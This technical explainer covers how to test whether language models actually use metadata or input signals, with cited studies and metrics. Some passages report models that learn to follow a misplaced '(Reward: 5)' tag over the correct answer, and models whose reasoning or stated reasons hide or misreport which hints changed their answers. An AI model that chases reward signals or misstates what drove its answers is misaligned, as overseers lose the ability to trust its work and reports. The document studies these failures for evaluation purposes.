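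Adding up the effects of shuffling each field alone does not solve this. For example, suppose a linear model outputs x₁ + x₂, where each field has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Shuffling either field alone raises the squared error by 2, for a total of 4. Shuffling them together, so that each pair stays intact, raises it by 2 · Var(x₁ + x₂), or 7.6. A model can also use two fields as substitutes, so that the error rises much more when both are shuffled than when either one is.

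When the signal is a sequence, such as a fridge's hourly temperature log, one can also shuffle the values within a single item, so the fridge keeps its own readings but in a random order. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?*, compared several such changes on four systems that answer questions about sequences of numbers, using 2,600 test items covering six kinds of task. The numbers in that study are the main evidence, not metadata, but the replacements work the same way.

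They reordered the values within each series, replaced them all with their mean ("flat"), replaced them with random numbers that had the same mean and spread ("noise"), or swapped in a series from another item. The two items in a swap came from the same dataset, task and subject area, and had the same number of series. The table shows two of the tasks. The forecasting error is scaled to the variability of the original series, and lower is better. One system, ChatTS, produced no forecasts they could score.

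| Task | System | Original | Reordered | Flat | Noise | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting, error | TimeOmni-1 | 1.74 | 1.93 | 1.32 | 2.06 | 26.85 |
| | Time-MQA | 2.26 | 2.29 | 2.11 | 2.26 | 23.38 |
| | TimeOmni-VL | 2.65 | 3.00 | 2.60 | 3.29 | 36.11 |
| Spotting anomalies, % right | TimeOmni-1 | 60.7 | 55.4 | 45.6 | 46.3 | 46.0 |
| | ChatTS | 62.5 | 68.9 | 45.6 | 58.6 | 54.4 |
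| | Time-MQA | 64.9 | 65.5 | 45.6 | 56.1 | 52.3 |
| | TimeOmni-VL | 70.9 | 56.5 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 47.0 |

In forecasting, swapping the series made the error at least ten times as large, while reordering the values hardly affected it. The systems clearly use the numbers, but they seem to use them mostly for the general level of the series. With only the swap, one might have concluded that they track how the series changes over time. Replacing every value with the mean even improved the forecasts. Chen and colleagues found that this moved nearly all forecasts towards the historical average, which lowered the error more often than it raised it for two of the three systems.

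For anomalies, the low score of 45.6% is what a system that reads the numbers correctly would get. A flat series has no anomalies, so the right answer is always "normal", and 45.6% of items originally had that answer. For the swaps, the chance-match formula shows that a random donor has the recipient's answer about half of the time, since 45.6% of items are normal and 54.4% are anomalous. A system that judged the new series exactly as well as the old one would therefore score about 50% against the original answers. The four systems scored between 46% and 54%.

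Chen and colleagues checked this problem on questions that compare two series, such as which has the larger range. For about 134 of these, they could calculate the right answer after each change. Reordering the values changed the right answer in only 6.7% of cases, as expected, since a range does not depend on order. The swap changed it in 50.4%, so after nearly half of the swaps, a system that reads the series had no reason to change a correct answer. Where the right answer changed, three of the systems gave the new one in 63–67% of cases and the fourth in 45%. Between 16% and 27% of the answers still matched the original series. Over all the changes to these questions, TimeOmni-1 scored 41.6% against the original answers and 72.8% against the recalculated ones.

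That is good evidence that these systems read the numbers on simple comparisons, but unreliably. The evidence doesn't extend to every task. On pattern recognition, ChatTS got 59.9% right with the original series, 59.1% with a swapped one and 59.2% with none. Removing the series changed 30.5% of its answers, but almost as many became right as became wrong.

### Shuffled metadata as a placebo

Shuffled metadata can serve as a placebo when an experimenter wants to know whether a new field helps because of its content or because it adds text. Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026) used it in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* to test a common practice in search systems. These systems cut documents into passages, turn each passage into an embedding and return the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Developers often put a path in front of each passage that gives the document's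 title and the headings above the passage. Any added text changes the embedding, so better results with a path don't show that the headings themselves helped.

For the placebo, Kuehlkamp and colleagues used real paths from other documents. They shuffled these among paths with the same number of levels, so the wrong paths looked like the right ones in format and typical length. They aimed to leave no path in its own document and counted the exceptions. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how much of the evidence for a query appears in the top ten results, with more credit for evidence near the top.

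True paths outperformed shuffled ones by 0.0099 on 200 Wikipedia articles (95% CI 0.0024 to 0.0173) and by 0.0161 on 1,585 research papers (95% CI 0.0114 to 0.0207). These effects are small, but they are in the same direction on two very different collections, and Kuehlkamp and colleagues chose the comparison before running the experiment.

The shuffled paths did no better than having no path. On Wikipedia, both scored 0.403, so nearly all of the true paths' advantage over the shuffled ones comes from having the right path. On the research papers, passages scored 0.125 with the true path, 0.117 without a path and 0.109 with a shuffled one, so the harm done by wrong paths accounts for about half of the difference between true and shuffled paths. A heading from another document has a meaning and could draw a passage towards queries about that document, although Kuehlkamp and colleagues call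 their placebo "semantically null". Comparing true with shuffled metadata measures the benefit of correct values and the harm of wrong ones together, so separating them requires a blanked condition.

The placebo also doesn't show which part of the path matters. In a further comparison on Wikipedia, the first level of the path alone raised the score from 0.403 to 0.412, and the full path raised it to 0.413. A matched shuffle within each document could show whether the section headings add anything, because it would keep the title correct and mix up only the headings.

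Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *MetaShare*, shuffled the notes that a self-improving agent receives about past failures. Their system repeatedly rewrites the program around a language model, tests each new version and records what it changed and how much the score rose or fell. Before the next attempt, the language model that proposes changes gets up to five of the best earlier changes and up to five of the worst. For the control, the researchers shuffled the descriptions among all the changes that had failed to improve the score, but left the figures beside them in place. The prompt still had the same number of notes, in the same style and of the same typical length. Because the descriptions came from the whole pool of failures, not just the five in the prompt, a note was unlikely to keep its original description.

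On 225 programming tasks, the median accuracy over five runs was 0.45 (95% interval 0.44 to 0.46) with the true failure notes and 0.38 (0.37 to 0.39) with the shuffled ones. The runs with true notes also reached their best version sooner, after 42 rounds instead of 65. Both prompts contained about the same amount of text, so extra text alone can't explain the differences.

Bhutani and colleagues attribute the difference to the match between each change and its outcome, but their shuffle supports a narrower claim. Every description in the shuffled notes still came from a change that had failed to help, so the general warning against it remained correct. The shuffle separated each description from the size of its loss and the origin of the attempt. It also meant that the five notes described arbitrary failures instead of the worst ones. The agent may have done better with the true notes because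 they described the most damaging changes, whether or not it used the figures. Shuffling the descriptions within the five selected notes would test this, although each note would get its own description back a fifth of the time.

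## Moving the signal to a chosen wrong value

In a directed replacement, the experimenter sets a metadata field to a wrong value that should push the model's answer in a known direction, then checks whether the answer moved that way. Blanking or shuffling the metadata can show that answers get worse without the right metadata, but it gives the experimenter no particular wrong answer to look for.

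In the vaccine example, the experimenter could change the fridge temperature from 11 °C to 5 °C. A model that uses the reading should then call the batch usable. With only two possible answers, though, any change of answer matches the prediction, so questions with more options make a better test. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 five-option questions right with the correct metadata and 50 right after the metadata is shuffled. It may have followed the wrong metadata on the questions it newly got wrong, or the odd prompts may have confused it. Suppose instead that a tag normally marks the best option, the experimenter moves it to a wrong one, and the model again gets 50 right. A confused model should scatter its 50 errors over the four wrong options, with 12 or 13 on the marked one, whereas a model that follows the tag should put most of them there. The "following rate" is the share of items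 on which the model gives the answer that the misleading signal points to.

This rate needs a baseline. A model with 80% accuracy that ignores the tag and spreads its errors evenly will still choose the marked option on 5% of the questions. The experimenter can measure the actual baseline by running the same questions without the tag, and should pick the marked option at random from the wrong ones, since a model may favor some wrong options even without a tag. The method also requires knowing which answer a value should lead to, which is possible for a temperature but not for a document's reference number.

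### A tag that always marked the right answer

Jia and Wu got very different results from the same models when they moved the tag instead of deleting it, as in the earlier test. They had fine-tuned open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, mainly on 8,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. In training, "(Reward: 5)" always appeared beside the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" beside the others. Because every training answer was correct, a model could learn to answer the question, look for the 5, or do both, and the training would not distinguish between these.

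They then tested the models on 300 new questions, placing the 5 beside a randomly chosen wrong option. They also trained versions with other words in place of "Reward", including the invented word "Florp", and tested each version with the word used in its training. They trained the controls on the same kind of question without tags and added the misplaced "Reward" tag only in the test.

| Percentage of questions | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
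|---|---|---|---|
| Follows misplaced tag, trained on "Reward" | 97.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Follows misplaced tag, trained on "Score" | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Follows misplaced tag, trained on "Temperature" | 99.7 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Follows misplaced tag, trained on "Florp" | 99.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Follows misplaced tag, control | 16.4 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| Correct with the tag removed, average of the four tagged versions | 78 | 78 | 72 |

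The deletion results in the last row don't show how closely the models followed the tag. The result for "Florp" shows that the tag always having been right was enough to create this dependence, even without any prior association between the word and good answers.

The word used at test time mattered. Jia and Wu trained a Qwen3 model on "Reward", then changed only that word in the test questions. The model followed "points" on 96.0% of them, "Florp" on 80.7%, "Temperature" on 54.7% and "Cost" on 23.3%. This ranking differed between models and prompt layouts, so it doesn't hold generally. But a test worded slightly differently from the training data can underestimate the model's dependence on the signal.

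The control figures are less solid than the near-100% rates. Rates in other control runs ranged from 8.7% to 32.0%, depending on the run and where the tags landed. A Qwen3 model trained only on general instructions, which had never seen a tagged question, followed the misplaced tag on 59.7% of questions. Perhaps Qwen3 already tends to follow such tags, and training on untagged questions made the controls rely more on the question. Jia and Wu acknowledge this possibility but did not measure how often the original models follow the tag in written answers. Tagged training clearly made models follow the tag almost every time, but the gap between 97% and 16% may exaggerate how much of this behavior was new.

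The position of the tag needs care because putting "(Reward: 5)" beside every option keeps the tag's format but no longer singles out an answer, which makes it a kind of blank. In an earlier set of runs with this placement, Qwen3 and Llama models trained with tags still got 80.0% and 74.3% right, while Gemma got only 37.3%. Deleting the tag instead would have made Gemma look about as robust as Qwen3.

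The other placement put the 5 beside a randomly chosen option, which could be the correct one. The tagged models chose the marked option on 99–100% of questions, and their accuracy fell to 22–26%, about the share of questions on which the tag was on the correct option. The Llama control was 83.7% accurate and chose the marked option on 25.3% of questions. A model that ignored the tag would have chosen it about as often, because the tag was on the correct option about a quarter of the time. Marking only wrong options keeps correct answers from being mistaken for reliance on the tag.

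### How reliable the tag had to be

Because a tag that is never wrong is an extreme case, Jia and Wu varied how often the tag marked the correct option during training, while keeping the training answers correct. On one set of science questions, Qwen3 followed misplaced tags on 94.6% of items when the training tags had always been right, and on 5.3% when they had been right half of the time. A tag that is right half of the time is still much more accurate than guessing among four options, but the model could answer 91.0% of these questions without a tag, so following it would have lowered the model's accuracy.

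On maths questions, the tag-following rate climbed steeply as the tags became more reliable, and was halfway through its rise when they were right about 86–94% of the time. Jia and Wu hypothesise that looking for a tag is easier to learn than solving problems, so training favours looking for a tag once the tags are rarely wrong. They did not measure how hard either rule is to learn.

The maths questions also differ from the everyday ones in that a simple deletion test would have revealed the problem. Without tags, models trained with perfectly reliable tags got only 32–41% of the maths questions right, compared with 81–87% for models trained with tags that were right half the time. The two sets of questions differed in training settings as well as subject, so the cause of the contrast is unclear.

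A model may need only a few tagged examples to learn to rely on the tag. When about 1% of the training questions (61 examples) carried a tag, Gemma's accuracy with a misplaced tag was 47.8%, compared with 81.5% for a separate control. The comparison is rough because the control's test was larger, but Gemma's accuracy with a misplaced tag kept falling as the share of tagged training questions rose, reaching 8.0% when 10% were tagged.

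Telling the models in the prompt to ignore the tag barely helped. Qwen3 still followed the misplaced tag on 291 of 300 questions (97.0%), down from 296, and Gemma followed it on 100%. Jia and Wu tried only one phrasing, so other instructions may work better. They also put the instruction into the training data, and the models still followed the tag in more than 99% of cases. This is less surprising, because the tag was always correct during training, so the models gained nothing by ignoring it.

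### A readout that always returned A

A following rate can also look plausible when the measurement has failed. In some experiments, Jia and Wu recorded whichever letter from A to E the model scored highest as the next token, instead of letting it write an answer. With the original Qwen3 model, this method returned A on all 300 questions, with or without a tag and wherever the tag was placed. The randomly chosen wrong option was A on 52 of the 300, so the apparent following rate was 17.3%.

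That number is close to the controls' rates and could easily be mistaken for mild reliance on the tag. It reappeared when they trained Qwen3 with direct preference optimization, a method that teaches a model to prefer one answer over another, with a setting called β that controls how closely the trained model stays to the original. The marked wrong option scored highest on 80.9% of questions at β = 0.05, 61.9% at β = 0.1 and 17.3% at β = 0.5. The readout at β = 0.5 was stuck on A, so that result doesn't show whether the model used the tag, even though the three rates together look like a dependence that fades as β rises.

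At β = 0.1, the readout was partly stuck, ranking A first on about three quarters of the questions when there was no tag. Jia and Wu therefore looked only at questions whose marked option was not A, and the readout still followed the tag on 52–58% of them. Comparing how often each letter comes out with and without tags would catch most failures of this kind. The readout can also disagree with what the model writes. For the model trained only on general instructions, the readout gave the same 17.3%, while the written answers followed the tag on 59.7% of questions.

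### Exchanging two track records

A source's track record indicates an answer less directly than the reward tag did, because the model has to connect what it knows about the source with what the source reports. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model makes this connection by swapping the records of two sources that disagree.

In one of their scenarios, a binder is in either the upper or the lower cabinet. A trusted record gives its location at 10:00. Later, observer 1 reports one location, A, and observer 2 reports the other, B. The question asks which location the evidence better supports at 14:00. In the version called HL, observer 1 was right in 7 of 8 earlier cases and observer 2 in 4 of 8. The LH version exchanges these records and changes nothing else. The swap effect is

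Δ = Pr(answer B | LH) − Pr(answer B | HL)

where each term is the share of scenarios in which the model chooses B. A model that always sides with the better record chooses B in every LH version and in no HL version, so its effect is 100 percentage points. One that gives the same answer in both versions scores 0, and one that always sides with the worse record scores −100. Any general preference for B affects both terms and so tends to cancel.

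No single answer is correct because nothing in the scenario establishes where the binder is at 14:00. Even the better observer has been wrong in one of eight cases. The evidence behind both reports shows only part of the binder's label, so it may concern a different binder, and the trusted 10:00 record gives some reason to stay with the location it names. The better track record could be a reason to choose between two otherwise similar reports, but in the warehouse example it settled the choice only with added assumptions about how the sources err. Zhang and colleagues avoid the issue by scoring the change between versions rather than the answers themselves.

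They ran 13 models on 500 scenarios. In a separate request, which could not influence the choice, they asked each model which observer had the better record. The table gives results for eight of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last column shows how the choice of B changed when its supporting text came before A's instead of after it.

| Model | Identifies the better record (%) | Swap effect (points) | Text-order effect (points) |
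|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2 | 0.7 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7 | 4.0 | −28.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | −0.2 |

Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol are the two extremes. On all 500 scenarios, their swap effects were again 0 and 100, respectively, although they identified the better source in 99.2% and 99.9% of cases.

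Qwen3.8-27B's average effect of zero is unlikely to hide changes in opposite directions, because it stayed at exactly 0 when Zhang and colleagues resampled the scenarios. Misreading the records doesn't explain the low effects. For Qwen3.5-27B, the effect was still 0.7 points when they kept only the scenarios in which the model had identified the better source in both versions. The same model did respond to its prompt, since it strongly favoured whichever location the text supported last.

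However, identifying the better record is a fairly narrow skill. When the two records were equal, Qwen3.5-27B never identified the tie in the controlled scenarios, and in a follow-up test it reported both counts correctly only 54.5% of the time.

The swap effect means little for the smallest models. Qwen3.5-2B gave so few answers in the required format that Zhang and colleagues could not calculate one. Qwen3.5-4B had a swap effect of 8.6 points, but on only 139 of the 300 pairs. Depending on the missing answers, its effect on all 300 could be anywhere from −41.7 to 49.3 points.

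In a second experiment on all 500 scenarios, they added text just before the final question and measured the swap effect again.

| Text added before the question | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Relevant facts restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts organised by source | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
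| Organised facts and a rule for weighing them | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The restated facts were already in the prompt, so they gave the larger models a reminder near the question but no new evidence. The rule was to consider each source's past reliability, among other things, and some of the last increase presumably came from following that instruction. A swap effect close to zero applies to a model with a particular prompt and is not a permanent trait of the model. When a further trusted record settled the location, all three models answered correctly every time, whatever the added text. An ordinary accuracy test on those questions would not have distinguished a swap effect of 1 from one of 64.

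### Inserting doubt into a model's reasoning

A directed replacement can also target a behaviour rather than a particular answer. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) asked four models to solve maths problems step by step and to write two percentages after each step: their confidence in that step and their confidence that everything so far was correct. Claude Opus 5.5, as judge, found the step with the first error. Theron then cut the solution off after that step, replaced both percentages with 95%, 50% or 10%, and let the model continue. If the model uses these numbers, lower ones should make it recheck its work and correct more of its errors.

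The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the right final answer. For comparison, it includes error-free solutions cut off after a step.

| Model | Wrong step, 95% | Wrong step, 50% | Wrong step, 10% | Correct step, 95% | Correct step, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 25.9 | 27.5 | 92.6 | 89.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 16.1 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 68.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7 | 7.8 | 8.4 | 69.7 | 62.1 |
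| Phi-4 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 93.8 | 75.7 |

All the inserted tags have the same format, so the differences come from the numbers and not from the presence of a tag. Lowering the number after a wrong step helped every model. Most of the benefit came from lowering it to 50%, and only Llama did clearly better at 10%. The models also used words such as "wait" and "mistake" more often after a 10% tag. The share of Phi-4's continuations that contained such words rose from 20.5% to 44.5%. Phi-4's results come from only 25 cut-off solutions, so its rates are imprecise, but the increase is large.

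The 10% tag was misleading when it followed a correct step, and it made all four models discard some good solutions. They responded to the number whether or not it was accurate, much as the warehouse model did with out-of-date tags.

The confidence percentages the models wrote themselves were almost useless for detecting errors. At the step with the first error, they averaged between 95% and 99.9%, hardly different from the percentages for sound work. Confidence numbers still affect what a model does next. Theron tested only models with up to 14.7 billion parameters and no special training in long reasoning, and newer reasoning models may monitor themselves better.

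### Stated use and measured use

The simplest way to find out whether a model used a field would be to ask it or read its reasoning. Directed replacement can check both, because the experimenter knows which answer the misleading value suggests and can see when the model switches to it.

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) put a block of metadata in front of multiple-choice questions. The block contained harmless details and an answer field that pointed to a random option. They ran each question with and without the block and kept the cases in which the model's answer changed to the option in the field. Another model then judged whether the written reasoning gave the field as a reason for the answer, rather than merely mentioning it.

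On everyday-knowledge questions, the scores for acknowledging the metadata field, corrected for chance changes, were 0.00 for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, 0.68 for Qwen3-32B and 0.72 for QwQ-32B. The last two are trained to reason at length before they answer. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on another model's reasoning, scored 0.02 for the metadata but 0.42 when the hint came as a Stanford professor's opinion. QwQ-32B scored lower for the professor's opinion (0.42) than for the metadata (0.72). A model that acknowledges one kind of hint may not acknowledge another.

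Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tracked the probability of the final answer after each reasoning step. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, reasoning that never acknowledged the field often still helped steer the model towards the marked option, raising its probability over successive steps. In the models trained to reason at length, the marked option was usually likely from the start, even when the reasoning acknowledged the field.

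The measured rate of acknowledgement also depends on which part of the output is searched and how the cases are classified. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models six kinds of hint, including metadata, on 498 questions. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but in only about 28.6% of the final answers, which are often all that a user reads. Young's three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

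A model can also credit information that made no difference, an error missed by counting admissions only where the hint mattered. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) measured both errors. They gave 11 leading models questions with a user's suggested answer and asked the models to end with a line naming what they had relied on. They also ran each question four times without the suggestion. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it but at most once in the four runs without it. They counted it as not influential if the model gave a different answer with the suggestion, or gave the suggested answer in at least three of the four runs without it.

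Nine of the models credited only 1–31% of the suggestions that influenced their answers. GPT-5 mini credited 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had not influenced its answer. Its average accuracy across the two kinds of case is 0.53, where guessing would give 0.50. GPT-5.5 credited 55% of the influential suggestions and 23% of the others, for an average of 0.66. This scoring is a little strict, since a model might really have checked its answer against a suggestion that only confirmed it. Even so, GPT-5 mini's statements are very weak evidence of whether a suggestion changed its answer.

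Asking a model to predict its behaviour doesn't remove the gap. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) tested models that work with both images and text by having them name the answer they would give if one of these inputs were missing. It repeated the test on two of the models with four alternative wordings. Actually withholding the input changed more answers than the models had predicted in 52 of 64 comparisons, and fewer in 4.

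Training can make the statements more accurate. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own responses, after correcting the final line of each to match the result of their removal test. The model's average score over influential and non-influential cases rose from 0.49 to 0.86. When they shuffled the corrected lines among the training examples, so that the model learned the format without the right labels, its score stayed at chance.

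## Measuring how the answers change

A replacement test produces at least two answers to every item, one with the true metadata and one with altered metadata. The same model can appear to rely on a field heavily or not at all, depending on how the experimenter compares these answers.

As before, N is the number of items and y_i is the correct answer to item i. The model's answer to item i is a_i with the true metadata and a′_i with the altered metadata. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

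### Comparing final answers

The most common measure is the accuracy drop, of which the shuffle drop is one example:

accuracy drop = (1/N) Σ ( 1[a_i = y_i] − 1[a′_i = y_i] )

The change in accuracy can be measured only on items with known answers. It is also a net figure, so an item that goes from right to wrong cancels one that goes from wrong to right, and a change from one wrong answer to another doesn't affect it.

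The flip rate counts every change and needs no answer key:

flip rate = (1/N) Σ 1[a_i ≠ a′_i]

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) uses this formula to measure how often a language model judging safety changes its verdict when the prompt explains an unfamiliar term. The flip rate counts sensible, harmful and random changes equally. With free-text answers, the experimenter also has to decide when two wordings count as the same answer.

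If b of N items go from right to wrong, c go from wrong to right and d change from one wrong answer to another, the accuracy drop is (b − c)/N and the flip rate is (b + c + d)/N. The drop can't exceed the flip rate, but it can be zero even when the flip rate is high.

For a directed replacement, let t_i be the answer that the misleading value points to:

following rate = (1/N) Σ 1[a′_i = t_i]

This rate misses any effect other than the predicted one, such as a model asking for a second reading when the temperature is changed. It also depends on whether N includes unreadable answers. If 60 of 100 answers follow the signal and 20 are unreadable, the rate is 60% of all items but 75% of the readable ones. Jia and Wu used all items for some datasets and only readable answers for others.

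They also report a stricter measure, the paired flip, which requires the same model to rank the correct option first without the tag and the marked wrong option first with it. In a test of 294 questions, their tagged Qwen3 and Gemma models ranked the marked option first every time, but only 79–81% of the questions were paired flips because the models got the rest wrong even without the tag.

### Comparing probabilities

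Changes to a prompt can alter a model's confidence without altering its answer. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, asked Qwen2.5-7B for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s. Their four versions of the problem differed only in the floor area of the laboratory, which is irrelevant. The model correctly answered 36 J every time, so the accuracy drop and the flip rate were both zero. But the log probability it gave the correct answer fell by 1.03 between the first version and the last, so the probability itself fell by nearly two thirds.

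On half of 140 such problems, the answer's log-probability fell by at least 0.5, a loss of about 39% of the original probability. This may overstate the loss of confidence a little, because the measure takes the largest of three falls and because the probability of one exact string can fall when the model shifts probability to another way of writing the same number.

To compare the probabilities of all possible answers at once, researchers often use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If p(k) and p′(k) are the probabilities of answer k before and after the change, and m(k) is their average, then

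JSD = ½ Σ p(k) · ln( p(k) / m(k) ) + ½ Σ p′(k) · ln( p′(k) / m(k) )

The divergence is 0 if the probabilities are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69, if they don't overlap. In the vaccine example, suppose blanking the temperature lowers the probability of "discard" from 0.9 to 0.6. The answer stays the same, but the divergence is 0.063. If the probability instead falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the answer changes, but the divergence is only 0.0002.

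The divergence doesn't show whether the model moved towards the correct answer or away from it. It can also pick up changes in phrasing if the experimenter computes it over every possible next word instead of just the answer options. This problem may be small in practice. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares prompts that carry a user's identity with neutral ones. It reports that 20 word pieces, mostly the beginnings of meaningful words, accounted for over 90% of the divergence in the high-divergence cases inspected.

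Total variation is easier to interpret:

total variation = ½ Σ | p(k) − p′(k) |

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 19 language models with 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies. The share of next-word choices that changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, with no adjustment for the model or the text. This ratio may not hold for metadata, because Felicio's explanation for it assumes small disturbances in no particular direction, while a metadata field often pushes many answers the same way. If blanking the temperature lowers the probability of "discard" from 0.9 to 0.6 on every item, the total variation is 0.3, but the flip rate is zero because "discard" is still the most likely answer.

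When the experimenter knows which way a value should push the answer, a signed shift keeps the direction:

signed shift = (1/N) Σ ( p′_i(t_i) − p_i(t_i) )

A positive value means that the model moved towards the answer the new value points to. Moves in opposite directions still cancel, and the shift doesn't show whether the model's predictions got better. For that, one can use the Brier loss:

Brier loss = Σ ( p(k) − y(k) )²

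Here y(k) is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. The loss ranges from 0 for a certain and correct forecast to 2 for a certain and wrong one. If the correct answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", a forecast of 70% yes has a loss of 0.18 and a forecast of 50% has a loss of 0.5. The Brier loss can change with the model's confidence even when accuracy stays the same. Like accuracy, though, it is an average, so better forecasts on some items can hide worse forecasts on others.

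Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or Spurious Cue?*, measured both direction and loss. They gave five language models ten of a person's answers to an international survey and asked for forecasts of other answers, such as whether the person had signed a petition. Each prompt named no country, the country where the person was surveyed, or one chosen at random from six. They used other respondents' answers to work out which way each country should move a forecast. For example, if 40% of people across the six countries have signed a petition but 60% have in the country shown, that country should move the forecast upwards, and the difference is 20 points. A forecast that rises from 45% to 50% has moved by 0.25 of that difference.

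Across 72 people and seven questions, giving the models a random country moved their forecasts by 0.214 on this scale (95% CI 0.174 to 0.258). Telling the models that the country was random made no detectable difference. The true country lowered the Brier loss by 0.040 (0.024 to 0.056), while a random country raised it by 0.014 (−0.003 to 0.032). In a separate set of 504 people, with full coverage for only two of the questions, a random country raised the loss by 0.010 (0.002 to 0.017). So random countries clearly moved the forecasts but probably made them only slightly worse.

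The size of the shift was also a poor predictor of how much the loss rose. Gemini 3.6 Flash's answers moved furthest towards the random country, by 0.397, but its loss rose by 0.016. Qwen3.7-Max's answers moved by 0.305, and its loss rose by 0.052.

### Splitting the shuffle drop in two

As with the retrieval placebo, a blanked run splits the shuffle drop into two parts:

true − shuffled = (true − blanked) + (blanked − shuffled)

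The first bracket is the benefit of true metadata and the second is the harm of wrong metadata. If a model is 84% accurate in the true condition, 78% in the blanked condition and 66% in the shuffled condition, the 18-point drop from true to shuffled consists of 6 points of benefit and 12 points of harm. Treating the whole drop as the value of having the field would overestimate that value threefold.

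The equation holds for any blanked accuracy, so it can't show whether the blank itself distorts the result. If the word "unknown" makes the model too cautious and its blanked accuracy falls to 72%, the same drop splits into 12 points of benefit and 6 of harm. Repeating the blanked run with a different kind of blank would reveal such a distortion.

Chance matches also distort the split. If the shuffle leaves a quarter of the items unchanged, the earlier formula gives 60% accuracy on the changed items, so a wrong value lowers accuracy by 78 − 60 = 18 points instead of 12.

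The results of Lyu and colleagues split between benefit and harm differently from the invented ones. The Brier loss was 0.054 lower with the true country than with a random one. Of that difference, 0.040 was benefit from the true country and 0.014 was harm from the random one. But the random country was the true one in a sixth of cases. If it helped in those cases as much as the true country did, a wrong country raised the loss by about 0.025. This correction is rough, because the prompt with the true country also stated that the survey had taken place there.

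The three accuracies form recognisable patterns. The numbers below are invented, and "equal" in practice means equal within the margin of error.

| True | Blanked | Shuffled | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 78 | 66 | Correct values help and wrong ones mislead |
| 84 | 78 | 78 | Correct values help; wrong ones do no net harm |
| 78 | 78 | 66 | Wrong values mislead; correct ones add nothing to the rest of the prompt |
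| 84 | 78 | 84 | The field's presence matters, not its value |
| 72 | 78 | 72 | The field's presence distracts the model, whatever its value |
| 78 | 78 | 78 | No net effect on accuracy, though individual answers may change |

When the true and shuffled accuracies are equal and both exceed the blanked one, the presence of a line such as "Fridge temperature" may be enough to prompt the model to take storage into account. The translation systems that improved as much with random context as with real context showed a similar pattern, although their benefit came from training. The blank itself may instead have lowered accuracy.

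### Equal accuracy, different answers

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that compressed models often had about the same accuracy as the originals even though many individual answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which two compression methods had accuracies of 74.28% and 73.70%, a difference of only 0.58 points, but 9.12% of the items were right only with the first method and 8.54% only with the second.

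Text in the prompt can have the same effect. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put meaningless text in front of up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. They used ten texts, each 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long and made of random strings of three to eight letters. Eight models answered each question 20 times without the text and twice with each text, using no reasoning or as little as the model allowed.

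For each question, they calculated the change in accuracy, Δ_i, averaged over the ten texts. They then computed two summaries:

instability = (1/N) Σ |Δ_i|

worst-tail degradation = the average loss among the 10% of questions that lost most

The table shows results for five of the models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. All figures except those in the first column are in percentage points.

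| Model | Accuracy without text (%) | Average change | Instability | Loss in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's overall accuracy didn't change, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of the questions fell by about 20 points. Across all four benchmarks, instability reached 13.6 points for one model, and the loss on the worst-affected tenth reached 53.2 points for another.

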